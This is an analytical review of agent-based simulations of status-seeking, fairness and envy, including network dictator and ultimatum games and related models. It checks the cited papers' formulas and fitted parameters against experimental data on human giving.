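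Suppose an agent gives 0.2 to each of three neighbours, who give it 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. It keeps 2.4 from its own three games and receives 0.9 from theirs, a total of 3.3. If c = 2, its wealth grows by 1.3.

A link yields 2 per cycle for the pair, whatever the partners give each other, so generosity creates no wealth here, unlike a contribution to a shared pot. Two partners with the same giving rate earn 1 each from their link. Agents get richer by having more links, and an agent whose partners are as generous as itself needs at least c links to cover its living cost, which means eight at c = 7.5.

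Each agent then adjusts its giving rate, x, by what Snellman and colleagues call hill climbing. It moves x up or down by a small step, 0.1 for the first 1,000 cycles and 0.01 after that. It keeps moving in the same direction if its status rose during the cycle and reverses if its status fell. This is a crude way to look for the best rate, because the agent checks only whether its status rose, not whether it rose faster than before. An agent that becomes more generous while its status rises by 1 per cycle will keep increasing its giving, even if it could have gained 2 by giving less.

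### The score that agents keep on each other

Agents also decide whom to play with. Agent i keeps a running score, Uᵢⱼ, of what agent j has done for i's status. For every cycle in which the two are linked, the program adds

(kᵢ − n + 1) × xⱼ − (j's gain in wealth)

where kᵢ is the number of i's neighbours and n is the number of neighbours that i and j share. A dollar from j raises i's utility by kᵢ + 1. But j gives the same amount to each neighbour they share, and every dollar that one of them receives costs i 1 in utility. Each dollar by which j itself gets richer also costs i 1. If i has four neighbours and shares one of them with j, and j gives 0.3 and ends the cycle 1 richer, the score rises by 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2.

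The preprint contains a slip where Snellman and colleagues regroup the change in status to isolate j's influence. The last term refers to i's own wealth but should refer to j's, as it does in the journal version.

After each cycle, i cuts its link to any neighbour with a score below zero and links to any other agent with a score of zero or more. Strangers have a score of zero, so agents trust them by default. Snellman and colleagues (2020) add that a new link forms only if both agents give each other a score of zero or more, but either agent can end a link alone.

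Without forgetting, a score stays where it was when the link broke, and the two agents never play again. The memory parameter γ0 prevents this by moving every score towards zero by up to γ0 per cycle. (The printed formula has the wrong sign in three of its four cases, but the intention is clear from the text.) With a large γ0, agents forgive quickly but also soon forget kindness.

Snellman and colleagues illustrate the effect with nine agents who are all linked to each other. One keeps everything and the other eight give everything. In one cycle the selfish agent collects 16, and they calculate that the others' scores for it fall by 16. This leaves out the living cost, which at c = 7.5 reduces the fall to 8.5. If γ0 = 2, the eight then cut the selfish agent off and take it back after four cycles. The selfish agent has earned 16 over the five cycles, whereas giving everything would have earned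 it 8 per cycle, or 40 in total.

### Two agents on their own

A pair with no other neighbours shows most clearly how much generosity the score demands. In one cycle j keeps 1 − xⱼ, receives xᵢ and pays c. The score that i keeps on j therefore changes by

2xⱼ − (1 − xⱼ + xᵢ − c) = 3xⱼ − 1 − xᵢ + c

If there is no forgetting and j's wealth stays above zero, the score doesn't fall as long as

xⱼ ≥ (1 + xᵢ − c)/3

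The table gives the least that j must give for i to keep the link indefinitely.

| Living cost | i gives nothing | i gives half | i gives everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one third in the top row is also the lowest offer that a BTH responder accepts in the ultimatum game, for the same reason. A more generous agent demands more from j, because its gifts make j richer. If both partners give the same share, that share must be at least (1 − c)/2, which is half without living costs and a quarter at c = 0.5. From c = 1 upwards, both can give nothing.

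Living costs make agents tolerate stinginess because the costs make their partners poorer. When j pays its living cost, i's score counts the loss in j's favour, while i's own living cost doesn't enter the score. Once living costs have taken all of j's money and keep it at zero, j has no gains to count against it, and i will keep the link even if j gives nothing. Snellman and colleagues instead present the living cost as outside pressure that forces agents to cooperate, which suggests that agents put up with bad partners because they need them.

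The score is also harsher than the utility function it is based on. Suppose c = 0 and both partners give 0.4. Each ends the cycle 1 richer and neither gains a lead, so each agent's utility rises by 1. Yet each one's score for the other falls by 0.2, and they soon part. The score leaves out the 0.6 that i keeps as dictator because j didn't give it to i, even though i could not have earned it without j. An agent that maximised the BTH utility would keep any partner who gave as much as it did, even if both gave nothing.

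The score is based on what others give an agent, not on what the relationship makes possible. People may well judge each other this way, but assuming so goes beyond assuming that they want to be ahead. Much of the pressure to share comes from this extra assumption.

### From chains to crowded networks

When both the living cost and the memory parameter are zero, the agents form pairs and short chains. With 100 agents, no chain has more than four members, but with 300 agents some have nine. Every linked agent gives everything.

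Snellman and colleagues suggest that agents without living costs have no reason to tolerate unfairness, but fairness requires giving only half. The hill-climbing rule probably explains why some give more. When two partners have equal giving rates, each one's status rises by 1 per cycle, so neither reverses the direction in which it is changing its rate. If both are becoming more generous, they continue until they give everything. If both are becoming less generous, they fall below half, use up any goodwill and separate for good, so only the generous pairs remain. This would also explain why the average giving rate across the population was just under 0.5 and about 42% of agents gave more than half.

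The agents form chains because groups in which everybody knows everybody are hard to keep together. In a fully linked group where each agent has k neighbours and gives x, every score changes by 2x − k + c per cycle. If c = 0, three agents can stay together only if all of them give everything, and four can't stay together at all. Forgetting makes up for a shortfall of up to γ0, so in general the group holds if

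k ≤ c + γ0 + 2x

This closely fits the simulation, where the average number of neighbours followed γ0 almost exactly when c = 0 and rose almost linearly with either parameter. It also suggests that generosity does little to sustain large groups, since giving everything instead of nothing allows only two more neighbours.

When agents forget nothing, raising the living cost c changes the network suddenly near c = 2. The chains grow longer and join up until most agents belong to one long chain or loop, and beyond that point the network becomes a tangle. Snellman and colleagues explained in 2020 that a link is worth about 1 per cycle to each partner, so an agent in a chain, with two neighbours, can't cover a living cost above 2. When γ0 is 2.5 or more, this jump doesn't occur because the network is already complicated at zero living cost.

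However, living costs alone don't produce sharing. With a large c and no forgetting, agents have plenty of links, but nearly all linked agents end up giving nothing, as the calculation for a pair predicts. In these simulations, agents keep sharing and stay well connected only when living costs are combined with forgetting.

When both parameters are fairly large, two kinds of structure appear side by side:

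- Trade associations are groups in which nearly everybody is linked to everybody else and the members have similar giving rates. Occasionally one breaks away from the rest of the network, and Snellman and colleagues then call it a cartel.
- Patron-client networks are looser. A generous agent has many stingier partners, who have few other links and hardly any with each other.

An agent that wants to be ahead may still become a patron, because a patron can gain more than its clients despite giving larger gifts. Suppose a patron has five clients with no other neighbours, and ignore living costs and forgetting. A dollar from a client raises the patron's utility by 6, because it puts the patron further ahead of all five clients, while a dollar from the patron raises a client's utility by only 2. The patron therefore tolerates small gifts, but the clients resent a rich patron unless it gives a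 lot. The smallest gifts that keep all the links are 91% from the patron and 27% from each client. With these gifts, the patron gains 1.82 per cycle and each client gains 1.64, because the patron takes part in ten games and each client in only two.

The Gini coefficient mostly rises with the living cost c and falls with γ0, although it fluctuates sharply when there is no forgetting. In one run that Snellman and colleagues describe, with c = 5 and γ0 = 0, the poorest agents have nothing and the richest have about four times the average, though nobody has more than 300. In another, with c = 0 and γ0 = 5, everyone accumulates tens of thousands and the gaps are relatively small. The text gives a Gini coefficient near 0 for the first run and just over 0.6 for the second. These values must be the wrong way round, and the journal version repeats the error.

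### The match with real dictators

To compare the agents with people, Snellman and colleagues held one parameter at 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10 and varied the other. They chose c = 7.5 and γ0 = 2 as the most realistic values. With these values, the average gift is about 25%, compared with 28% in Engel's data, and about 12% of agents give more than half, the same share as in his data. They conclude that the results make the BTH more credible.

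The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Snellman and colleagues adjusted two free parameters to match two numbers. Neither parameter corresponds to anything an experimenter can measure, as they acknowledge, so no independent evidence confirms the values of 7.5 and 2. In the model's favour, the average gift stays around or above a quarter for any γ0 of 2.5 or more, whatever the living cost. The share of very generous agents depends more on the settings. With γ0 at 5 or above, it is between 20% and 35%, well above the figure for people.

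The model can be tested more fairly against a figure that was not used to fit it. In Engel's data, over a third of real dictators give nothing. In the run that Snellman and colleagues show for the fitted values, giving rates cluster near 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5, but not at zero. Snellman and colleagues explain that giving nothing and giving half have no special meaning to their agents, and suggest that this might change if agents competed for goodwill as well as wealth. The mismatch is still awkward for the hypothesis, because the BTH utility best describes dictators who keep everything, and these are missing from the simulation.

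The fit also depends on the number of agents. With the same parameters and 150 agents, about 20% give more than half. With 400 agents, under 10% do, and the average gift falls to slightly below 20%. Simulating a larger society would therefore require fitting the parameters again.

The target is loose. The studies that Snellman and colleagues list have average gifts ranging from about 20% to 39%, and they argue that 25% falls comfortably within the range. Small changes in procedure greatly change how much human dictators give. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues cut giving by about half by making sure that not even the experimenter knew who gave what. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators identify the receivers and learn something about them, the average gift was 52%, and about 40% of dictators gave more than half. FORRT's *Dictator games* entry lists a 2014 check of Engel's analysis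 by Zhang and Ortmann, which upheld most of his results. The exception was that dictators give less when they can also take money from the other player, an effect Engel had not found to be significant. The simulated agents can't take money. If they could, an agent that followed the BTH utility in a single game would take as much as possible.

A deeper mismatch is in the reason for giving. Simulated agents share because a partner can leave them, but in most dictator experiments the two players meet once and the receiver can do nothing. Hoffman's result suggests that part of real giving depends on who might be watching. That fits a model in which generosity protects relationships, but the half of giving that remains under anonymity does not. One possible reply is that people bring habits from daily life into the laboratory. *More Than Opinions* (Krakovská and Hanel, 2025) mentions models of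 the ultimatum game in which lessons from repeated play carry over to single games in a similar way. If so, the simulation models how people form the habit of giving, and its match with laboratory averages tests it only indirectly.

### A run without the relative term

The title of the 2018 paper calls status maximization a source of fairness. To show this, Snellman and colleagues would need to remove the relative-status term from the agents' utility and see whether the sharing stops, but they report no such run.

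If λ were set to 0 and every other rule left alone, the score would rise by xⱼ each cycle and never fall below zero, so no agent would ever cut a link and everyone would soon have 99 neighbours. At c = 7.5, even an agent that gave everything would get richer every cycle from the others' gifts, so no agent would ever reverse the direction in which it was adjusting its giving rate. About half of the agents would drift up to giving everything and half down to giving nothing. The average gift in this society of purely selfish agents would be about 50%, only because of the way they search. A useful control therefore needs a better search rule, one that compares this cycle's gain with the last one's.

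With a better rule, purely selfish agents in this network would give nothing, since nobody would leave them for it. Here the relative term does real work. With a relative weight of λ, two equally generous partners who have no other neighbours stay together only if each gives at least

λ(1 − c)/(1 + λ)

Without living costs, the smallest share a partner will accept is zero at λ = 0, a third at λ = 0.5, half at λ = 1 and two thirds at λ = 2. Agents who mind their partners' gains demand more, so stingy agents risk losing them as partners. This is the strongest support for the paper's title. Similarly, a few envious players can make a whole group contribute when punishment is possible.

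Selfish agents are so undemanding here only because links are free and unlimited. If each agent could have only five partners, it would gain money by replacing a stingy one with a more generous one, so its partners would have to share to keep their places. A control should therefore limit how many partners selfish agents can have. If they also gave about a quarter, the wish to be ahead would not be needed to explain the gifts. If they gave far less than BTH agents under the same limit, Snellman and colleagues would have the evidence needed to support the claim in their title.

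Other models suggest that the gifts would survive. Krakovská and Hanel review several ultimatum game models in which players care only about their own earnings and can change partners. In a model by Gao and colleagues, offers become fairer when players can drop partners who offer too little for a deal. Miyaji and colleagues found that offers became very generous when dissatisfied responders could find new partners, and greedy when dissatisfied proposers could. In a model by Debove and colleagues, offers became fair when players lost little by switching partners, even though some players proposed more often than others. *Evolution of favoritism and group fairness in a co-evolving three-person ultimatum game* (2016) reports that with frequent switching, proposers came to treat both responders fairly, and generous proposers acquired more neighbours. When switching was rare, the proposer favoured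 one responder. Krakovská and Hanel also simulated a population in which agents met at random instead of choosing partners, and offers settled between 3% and 9%.

Responders in all these models can refuse an offer, so part of the fairness may come from refusals. *Emergence of fairness behavior driven by reputation-based voluntary participation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the dictator game, where a receiver can't refuse a division but may be able to avoid the game. Dictators either split the money equally or gave almost nothing. An observer labelled each dictator good or bad, and the researchers tested all 256 possible labelling rules. When everybody had to play, the proportion of fair splits stayed below 34% under every rule, so reputation alone did not make most splits fair. When receivers could walk away from bad dictators half of the time, 16 of the rules produced more than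 55% fair splits. Strategies that earn more than others spread, which is a kind of comparison, but the players themselves don't care whether they are ahead or behind.

Experiments on partner choice give some guidance on which link rule to use. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) let people choose partners in a modified dictator game. People tended to choose a poor but fair partner over a rich but stingy one, especially when wealth was likely to change. This supports Snellman and colleagues' decision to have agents judge each other by how they are treated. But when two partners were equally fair, people typically preferred the richer one, whereas the BTH link rule does not distinguish between them and the utility function ranks the poorer one higher.

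In *Social environment-based opportunity costs dictate when people leave social interactions*, participants received shares of money from a virtual partner every few seconds and decided when to move on to another. When they left depended on how fair both the current partner and the other possible partners were. A BTH agent, by contrast, cuts a partner when the score falls below zero, even if every other partner would be worse.

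## Other simulated societies: refusable offers, fixed ranks and envy

A receiver in the network dictator game can leave a stingy partner but can't turn down a gift. In 2020, Snellman and colleagues changed the game to let some receivers refuse.

### Offers that agents can refuse

In the 2020 model, each transaction is a dictator game with probability d and an ultimatum game otherwise. The program chooses separately for each transaction, so within one cycle an agent may have to accept one neighbour's offer but be free to refuse another's. Snellman and colleagues interpret d as the norms people have absorbed about which kind of transaction is appropriate. Besides its giving rate x, each agent has an acceptance threshold y, and in an ultimatum game it refuses any share below y.

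Agents search for good values of x and y at the same time. Each picks a random direction, such as offering slightly more and demanding slightly less, and keeps going until its utility falls, then picks another. Agents still keep scores on each other, but after a refusal the score counts only the proposer's gain in wealth that cycle, not the gift. The living cost remains, but there is no longer a memory parameter, so agents never forgive.

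When half the games are dictator games, 100 agents form mostly pairs at a living cost of c = 0.3, longer chains at 1.1 and a connected network at 3. The same sequence appears whatever the share of dictator games, but the shift from chains to networks comes at a living cost of about 0.6 when all games are ultimatum games and about 2 when all are dictator games. This shift became sharper as Snellman and colleagues raised the number of agents from 50 to 1,000, as expected of a true phase transition rather than an artefact of small numbers. The order in which agents played made no difference.

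The boundary for mixtures of the two games is taken to be the point where the average number of neighbours passes two, the most a chain allows. The last column of the table gives the average income per cycle from two equally generous neighbours if every ultimatum offer failed.

| Share of dictator games (d) | Living cost at the shift | Income from two neighbours if all ultimatum offers fail |
|---|---|---|
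| 0% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 16% | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| 63% | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 1.70 |
| 99% | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| 100% | about 2.1 | 2 |

Snellman and colleagues explain the boundary by how much agents need to earn. In the dictator game, a link is worth 1 per cycle. If some offers fail, it brings in less, so agents need a third neighbour at a lower living cost than in the dictator game.

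This fits the top of the table only if refusals are very common. For two neighbours to bring in just 0.6, 70% of offers must fail, whereas people refuse about 16%. It doesn't fit the lower rows. At d = 85%, two neighbours bring in at least 1.70 on average, which covers a living cost of 1.5, yet the network is already complex. Some agents may earn less than that average because their neighbours give less than they do. The jump in the last two rows may also come partly from the search rule, because agents who play only dictator games have no threshold to adjust and reverse direction when their utility falls.

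Another possible reason comes from the scores. Suppose two agents, i and j, are each other's only neighbours, c = 0.5, and i gives 0.3 while j gives 0.1. If i accepts, j ends the cycle 0.7 richer, and i's score for j changes by 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, which soon ends the link. If i refuses, j gets only 0.3 and pays 0.5, so the score rises by 0.2 as long as j has savings to lose. In general, an agent with one neighbour scores that neighbour higher after refusing an offer of less than a third than after accepting it. Refusals can therefore hold a network together by making stingy agents poorer.

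### Whether more links mean more cooperation

Snellman and colleagues conclude that reciprocity makes complex communities easier to form. They reason that the ultimatum game is more reciprocal than the dictator game because both players have a say, and that societies based on dictator games need more than three times as much outside pressure to sustain complex structures. They call this a promising result for the BTH, since one would expect reciprocity to have the same effect in real societies.

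The simulations don't show that agents in the better-connected societies cooperate more. The study reports the number of neighbours, the distances between agents and the sizes of clusters, but not how much agents give, how often they refuse or how rich they become. If its explanation is right, agents in the ultimatum society link to more neighbours because more of their deals fail, and they earn less despite the extra links. With 70% of offers refused, an agent with three neighbours earns 0.9 per cycle, while an agent in a chain of dictators earns 2.

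The term "reciprocity" also overstates what the ultimatum game adds, which is only the power to veto an offer. Agents in both games already repay good and bad treatment through their scores. Snellman and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of how reciprocal a game is. The share of the available money that agents manage to divide would be a more direct test of cooperation. In the dictator game, that share is always 100% because recipients cannot refuse.

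Under the changed rules, pairs, chains and networks still appear in that order as living costs rise. The 2020 results don't include giving rates, so it is unclear whether the sharing found in 2018 also persists.

### Fixed ranks and chosen values

In the 2017 model of Snellman and colleagues, each agent has a rank a between 0 and 100, which could stand for the luxury goods it owns, but no money to share. Each also has an opinion x, from −1,000 to 1,000, on what rank is worth. An agent with a positive x thinks high-ranked agents are better, one with a negative x thinks they are worse, and one with x = 0 thinks everyone is equal. Ranks never change, so agents can gain status only by changing their opinions or their friends.

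An agent's social value is

Vᵢ = Pᵢ × (xᵢ + sum of its neighbours' opinions)

where Pᵢ, the "ranking pressure", adds up the gaps between the agent's rank and everybody else's and divides by the range of ranks. It is positive for agents above the average rank and negative for those below. The agent's own opinion contributes what Snellman and colleagues call self-esteem, and its neighbours' opinions contribute the esteem of others. The BTH utility then applies to V instead of wealth.

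Every step, each agent nudges its opinion up or down by the same kind of hill climbing as in the later models. Every 100 steps, the agents reconsider their links. A new link with j changes i's utility by

Vᵢ − Vⱼ + (kᵢ + 2)xⱼPᵢ − xᵢPⱼ

Here Vᵢ − Vⱼ is i's existing lead over the new neighbour. The next part is j's esteem for i. It raises i's value, so it counts once in the absolute term and once in the comparison with each of i's kᵢ + 1 neighbours, including j. The last part is the esteem that i gives j. The link forms only if both agents gain.

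Take two agents above the average rank, with k neighbours each, and suppose that everyone involved has the same positive opinion x. Then Vᵢ = (k + 1)xPᵢ, and likewise for j. Substituting these values and dividing by x, i gains if

(2k + 3)Pᵢ > (k + 2)Pⱼ

When k is large, this means that Pᵢ must exceed half of Pⱼ. Since P is proportional to the distance from the average rank, i accepts j if

aᵢ > (aⱼ + average)/2

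The higher-ranked agent always passes this test, so the lower-ranked one decides. With an average of 50, an agent at 70 refuses to link to one at 100, because it would lose more by being outranked than it would gain from the friend's esteem. In the models based on wealth, the utility alone would make an agent refuse anyone richer, whereas here esteem can make up for being outranked, up to a point.

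An agent at 100 therefore links only to agents above 75, an agent at 75 only to those above 62.5, and so on. Snellman and colleagues infer that the top quarter of agents forms one cluster, the next eighth another and the next sixteenth a third, with the same pattern mirrored below the average. The condition doesn't quite imply this, because an agent at 74 should accept one at 76, although they fall in different clusters. Once the clusters exist, they stay separate because their members have different numbers of neighbours. If agent j has twice as many neighbours as agent i, the condition becomes roughly Pᵢ > Pⱼ, so i refuses everyone in the larger cluster who outranks it.

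The simulations produce these clusters. Agents far from the average rank have many neighbours and strong opinions. Those near it have few neighbours because they do badly whichever end of the ranking counts as the top. In societies of 50, the largest connected group contains about 40% of the agents, and the high and low ranks split into camps that each consider themselves superior. Snellman and colleagues compare the camps to echo chambers. They also suggest that early human groups may have split and migrated for similar social reasons, but the only evidence for this is the resemblance.

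### Contrarians

Some agents adopt an opinion that lowers their own standing. Snellman and colleagues call them contrarians. Their share grows with the size of the society, from 5.4% of agents in societies of 50 to 13.8% in those of 250, 24.9% in those of 500, and 38.5% in a single run with 1,000.

Contrarians mostly befriend contrarians from the other end of the ranking. Suppose an agent with ranking pressure P = 10 has the opinion −1, so its self-esteem is −10, and has five low-ranked friends who each admire high ranks with an opinion of 1. Its social value is then 10 × (−1 + 5) = 40. Its friends have negative ranking pressures, so its low opinion of high ranks raises their value too. Each side gives up some self-esteem in return for more admiration. These friendships connect clusters that would otherwise be separate, and in societies of 500, more than 95% of agents belong to one connected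 group.

The analysis of why contrarians appear is less successful. An agent above the average gains by raising its opinion only if it gains more than its rivals do when they raise theirs. Snellman and colleagues use estimated cluster sizes to calculate that this requires a rank above 50 + 5N/(k + 1), where N is the number of agents and k is the number of neighbours. With N = 500 and a cluster of 125, the threshold is 70, but in the simulation it is nearer 80. The formula also doesn't explain why larger societies have more contrarians, as they claim, because the number of neighbours grows almost in proportion to N, so the threshold hardly changes. A simpler possible explanation is that contrarians need enough partners at the other end of the ranking, and a society of 50 has fewer than three contrarians in total.

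Surveys could test the 2017 model's prediction that people care most about the qualities in which they are far from average and least about those in which they are close to it.

### Envy that splits a society

The agents in the BTH models start out different, with random ranks or giving rates. *Self-induced class stratification in competitive societies of agents* (2020), by the physicist Claudius Gros, studies whether comparison alone can divide agents into classes when they differ only in their starting strategies. Gros uses the example of friends buying wine for a tasting. The shops differ in quality and have only one bottle of each vintage, so when two friends visit the same shop, one gets a worse bottle.

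Each agent chooses every shop with some probability p. Its payoff from shop i is

vᵢ − κ × (expected number of other agents there) + εp × log(R/average R)

where vᵢ is the value of the shop, κ the strength of competition, ε the strength of envy, and R the agent's average payoff, including the envy term. Agents then shift probability towards shops with higher payoffs. Gros calls the last term envy, but it is positive for agents above the average, so it also includes pleasure in being ahead. It depends on ratios, as in Duesenberry's utility.

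Without envy and with κ = 0.3, 100 agents spread out over 65 of 100 shops. The 35 best shops have two regular customers each and the other 30 have one. Payoffs range widely, but there is no clear line between rich and poor. When envy (ε) reaches about 0.75, the society divides into two classes. At ε = 0.8, 20 upper-class agents each have a shop of their own, while the other 80 agents choose shops at random, all with the same probabilities. By Gros's formulas, lower-class agents get 69% of the average payoff and upper-class agents get 225%. When ε is above about 2.2, usually only one upper-class agent remains, a state Gros calls monarchy. As envy grows, the income of a member of either class hardly changes, but the upper class shrinks, so average income falls.

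Gros (2021) argues in *Collective strategy condensation* that classes form when options differ in value and people compete for them and care how they do relative to others. All three conditions are common in real life, so the result looks very general.

Gros's result depends, however, on an unusual feature of the envy term, which is multiplied by p. Envy counts in full for an agent that always goes to the same shop, but only a tenth as much for one that divides its visits equally among ten shops. Poor agents can therefore reduce the effect of envy on their utility by choosing at random. A BTH agent can't do this, because its deficit counts in full whatever it did to get there. Gros's result therefore doesn't show that BTH agents would split into classes.

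In Gros (2022), *Collective strategy condensation towards class-separated societies*, agents compare incomes instead of total payoffs, because nobody can observe how envious others feel. The lower class again consists of agents who all choose at random with the same probabilities, and an income gap separates them from the rest. When envy varies between agents, the more envious ones tend to end up in the lower class. Raising average envy, ε, from 1 to 4 lowers average income from 1.85 to 1.58. When all agents are equally envious, average reward, which includes the envy term, rises slightly as income falls.

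To estimate how envious people are, Gros applies the same utility to the ultimatum game. A responder offered a share s has utility s + ε log(2s) from accepting, and refuses if this is negative. He takes 40% as the lowest acceptable offer, which gives ε of about 1.75. Payoffs in his model society span a range three times as large as the sum in the game, so he multiplies ε by three and gets 5.25, above the value of about 2.5 at which classes are established. He concludes that human societies may well be in the class-divided state.

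The 40% threshold is too high because it is based on how rarely proposers offer less, and many responders would accept less. A threshold of 30% gives ε of about 0.59, or 1.76 after multiplying by three, which falls between 1.5 and 2, where the transition is only beginning. A difference of ten percentage points in one laboratory measure therefore determines whether the model predicts a class society.

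### Agents who gain from others' happiness

In the BTH utility, a neighbour's success always hurts. Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2026), in *The pursuit of happiness*, allow it to help. Their agent, which they call *homo-felix*, has the happiness

uᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)πᵢ + Σpᵢⱼuⱼ + hᵢ

where πᵢ is its payoff, uⱼ is a neighbour's happiness, and hᵢ is a baseline that they call status, covering things such as health and security. The weight pᵢⱼ is positive if i cares about j and negative if i is spiteful. Caring and spite both have a cost, qᵢ, which reduces the pleasure an agent takes in its own payoff. Agents adjust the weights in whatever direction makes them happier.

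In the simplest version, an agent can put a total weight of at most P on others, and at that limit its own payoff no longer counts. If P = 0.5 and the agent's payoff is 3, it gains by caring about a neighbour whose happiness is above 6, because half of 6 is 3, and it gains by spite only towards a neighbour whose happiness is below −6. Agents in this model therefore care about the happiest people around them and direct spite at the worst off, while rich agents tend to be selfish. Princepe and colleagues prove that no agent is spiteful unless some agent's baseline status is negative.

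Comparison matters in both theories but has opposite effects. The money-burning experiments, in which the rich were the main targets, support the BTH on this point. Surveys in which people are more satisfied among richer neighbours fit homo-felix better.

The ultimatum game is a harder test for homo-felix. A spiteful responder accepts only shares of at least P/(1 + P), which is one third at P = 0.5. This is Kirchsteiger's formula again, so a spiteful homo-felix and a BTH agent refuse the same offers. But such a responder accepts the offer in a stable outcome only if the proposer's baseline status is below about −1.33 times the sum at stake. In this theory spite is a response to misery, but comfortable students regularly refuse low offers.

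In a simulated public good with 100 agents, each contributor loses 0.8 to give every other agent 1. At very low average status, agents are selfish or spiteful and nobody contributes. As status rises, more agents care about others and contribute, but contributions collapse at high status, when everybody cares about someone. While some agents are still selfish, a caring agent can ignore its own losses. Once the agent it cares about also cares about somebody, its own payoff matters again, and at the limit of P = 0.7 used here, losing 0.8 outweighs the benefit.

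### Fair offers without a wish to be ahead

Chen, Belmonte and Griffin (2020), in *Imitation of Success Leads to Cost of Living Mediated Fairness*, simulate the ultimatum game with living costs but without a status motive. Each agent has an offer, a lowest acceptable share and some savings. In every round, it plays a randomly chosen partner and pays the living cost. It then replaces its offer and its lowest acceptable share with the averages of those of all richer agents, weighted by how much richer each one is. For example, if only two agents are richer, one by 1 with an offer of 0.2 and the other by 3 with an offer of 0.6, its new offer is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5. Agents whose savings run out die, and offspring of the survivors, more often of the richer ones, replace them.

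Across all simulations, offers average 43% of the sum and demands 20%. Real people offer about 40% on average. As the living cost rises from 0.1 to 0.4, offers fall from 42–54% to 28–41%, while demands hardly change. Living costs also made agents give less in the version of the network dictator game without forgetting.

The fair offers are largely a product of how the simulation starts. Initial demands are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an offer of x has a chance x of being accepted and earns the proposer x(1 − x) on average, which is highest at one half. Agents who offer about half get rich early, and the others copy them. Agents who demand little also get rich, so demands fall. Copying eventually makes all agents the same, and then nothing changes. An agent could then do better by offering 21% instead of 43%, but none tries it. If agents occasionally tried different strategies, offers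 would probably fall. Offers were far smaller in Krakovská and Hanel's simulation of random meetings.

Chen and colleagues also compare their average demand of 20% with the 16% of offers that real responders refuse. This comparison is valid only if offers are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. In the final populations every offer exceeds every demand, so nobody refuses anything, whereas people in experiments keep refusing offers.

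These agents don't want to be ahead, but they compare themselves with others when deciding whom to copy. A relative term in the learning rule can therefore produce fair offers even when the utility has none. Unlike the BTH, this term gives an agent no reason to refuse an offer when refusing lowers its own payoff.

### Wealth that raises the stakes

In the BTH models, wealth matters only for comparison, and the sum in each game is fixed. In Lee, Jeong and Lee (2026), *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation*, partners play for larger sums when they are richer, an idea from a 2010 model by Chadefaux and Helbing. The agents stand in a ring and either cooperate or defect with their neighbours. An agent's payoff from a neighbour is

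0.01 × (wealth of the poorer of the two) × (1 if the neighbour cooperates, minus r if the agent cooperates)

where r is the cost of cooperating as a share of the benefit. Agents take turns to adopt the strategy of one of their neighbours, usually the one with the higher payoff.

If wealth doesn't affect the stakes, cooperation spreads only when r is below 0.5. A cooperator between two cooperators earns 2(1 − r), and a defector at the edge of a group of cooperators earns 1, so when r is above 0.5 the agents at the edge copy the defector. When wealth does affect the stakes, the limit rises to about 0.695. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators grow richer every round, while defectors surrounded by defectors stay at their starting wealth. At r = 0.68, defection spreads at first, but increasingly slowly. The difference in wealth at the edge grows until an agent earns more by cooperating with a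 rich neighbour than by exploiting a poorer one. Cooperation spreads if each agent near the edge is at least 56% richer than the next one towards the defectors.

Randomness in whom agents copy usually harms cooperation, because it scatters cooperators among defectors. On a ring it helps, because the edge between cooperators and defectors moves back and forth over the same places for longer, which gives wealth more time to build up. On a two-dimensional grid, a moderate amount is best for cooperation, and too much breaks up the groups of cooperators.

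The agents in Lee and colleagues' model don't care about being richer than anybody else, and the inequality between them makes cooperation advantageous. In the experiment by Nishi and colleagues, where visible wealth reduced cooperation, the cost and benefit of each act were fixed, so rich cooperators had no such advantage. A combined model would have to weigh this advantage against a BTH agent's dislike of making its neighbours richer.

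### Learning agents

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five artificial agents by trial and error in two video games, applying the Fehr–Schmidt utility to each agent's recent rewards. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean its water supply. Purely selfish agents failed at this, while groups whose members disliked being ahead succeeded, with two agents doing most of the cleaning. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick them too fast, and disliking being behind worked better. One envious agent in five was enough because it fined the others, though the fines cancelled much of the gain. Each fine reduced the agent's own reward by 1 and its target's by 50. A BTH agent with λ = 1 and four neighbours would count that as a loss of 5 and a gain of 50, so it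 would fine careful and greedy pickers alike. Hughes and colleagues noted that agents who dislike being ahead are easy to exploit and that unequal games need careful tuning. Their method also requires every agent to see the others' rewards. Papers from 2026 address several of these problems. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* studies cooperation between agents that can't observe each other's rewards, and *Fairness over Equality* deals with correcting social incentives when the players' situations differ. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines altruism with a concern for fairness, and *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* draws on neuroscience to shape the agents' rewards.
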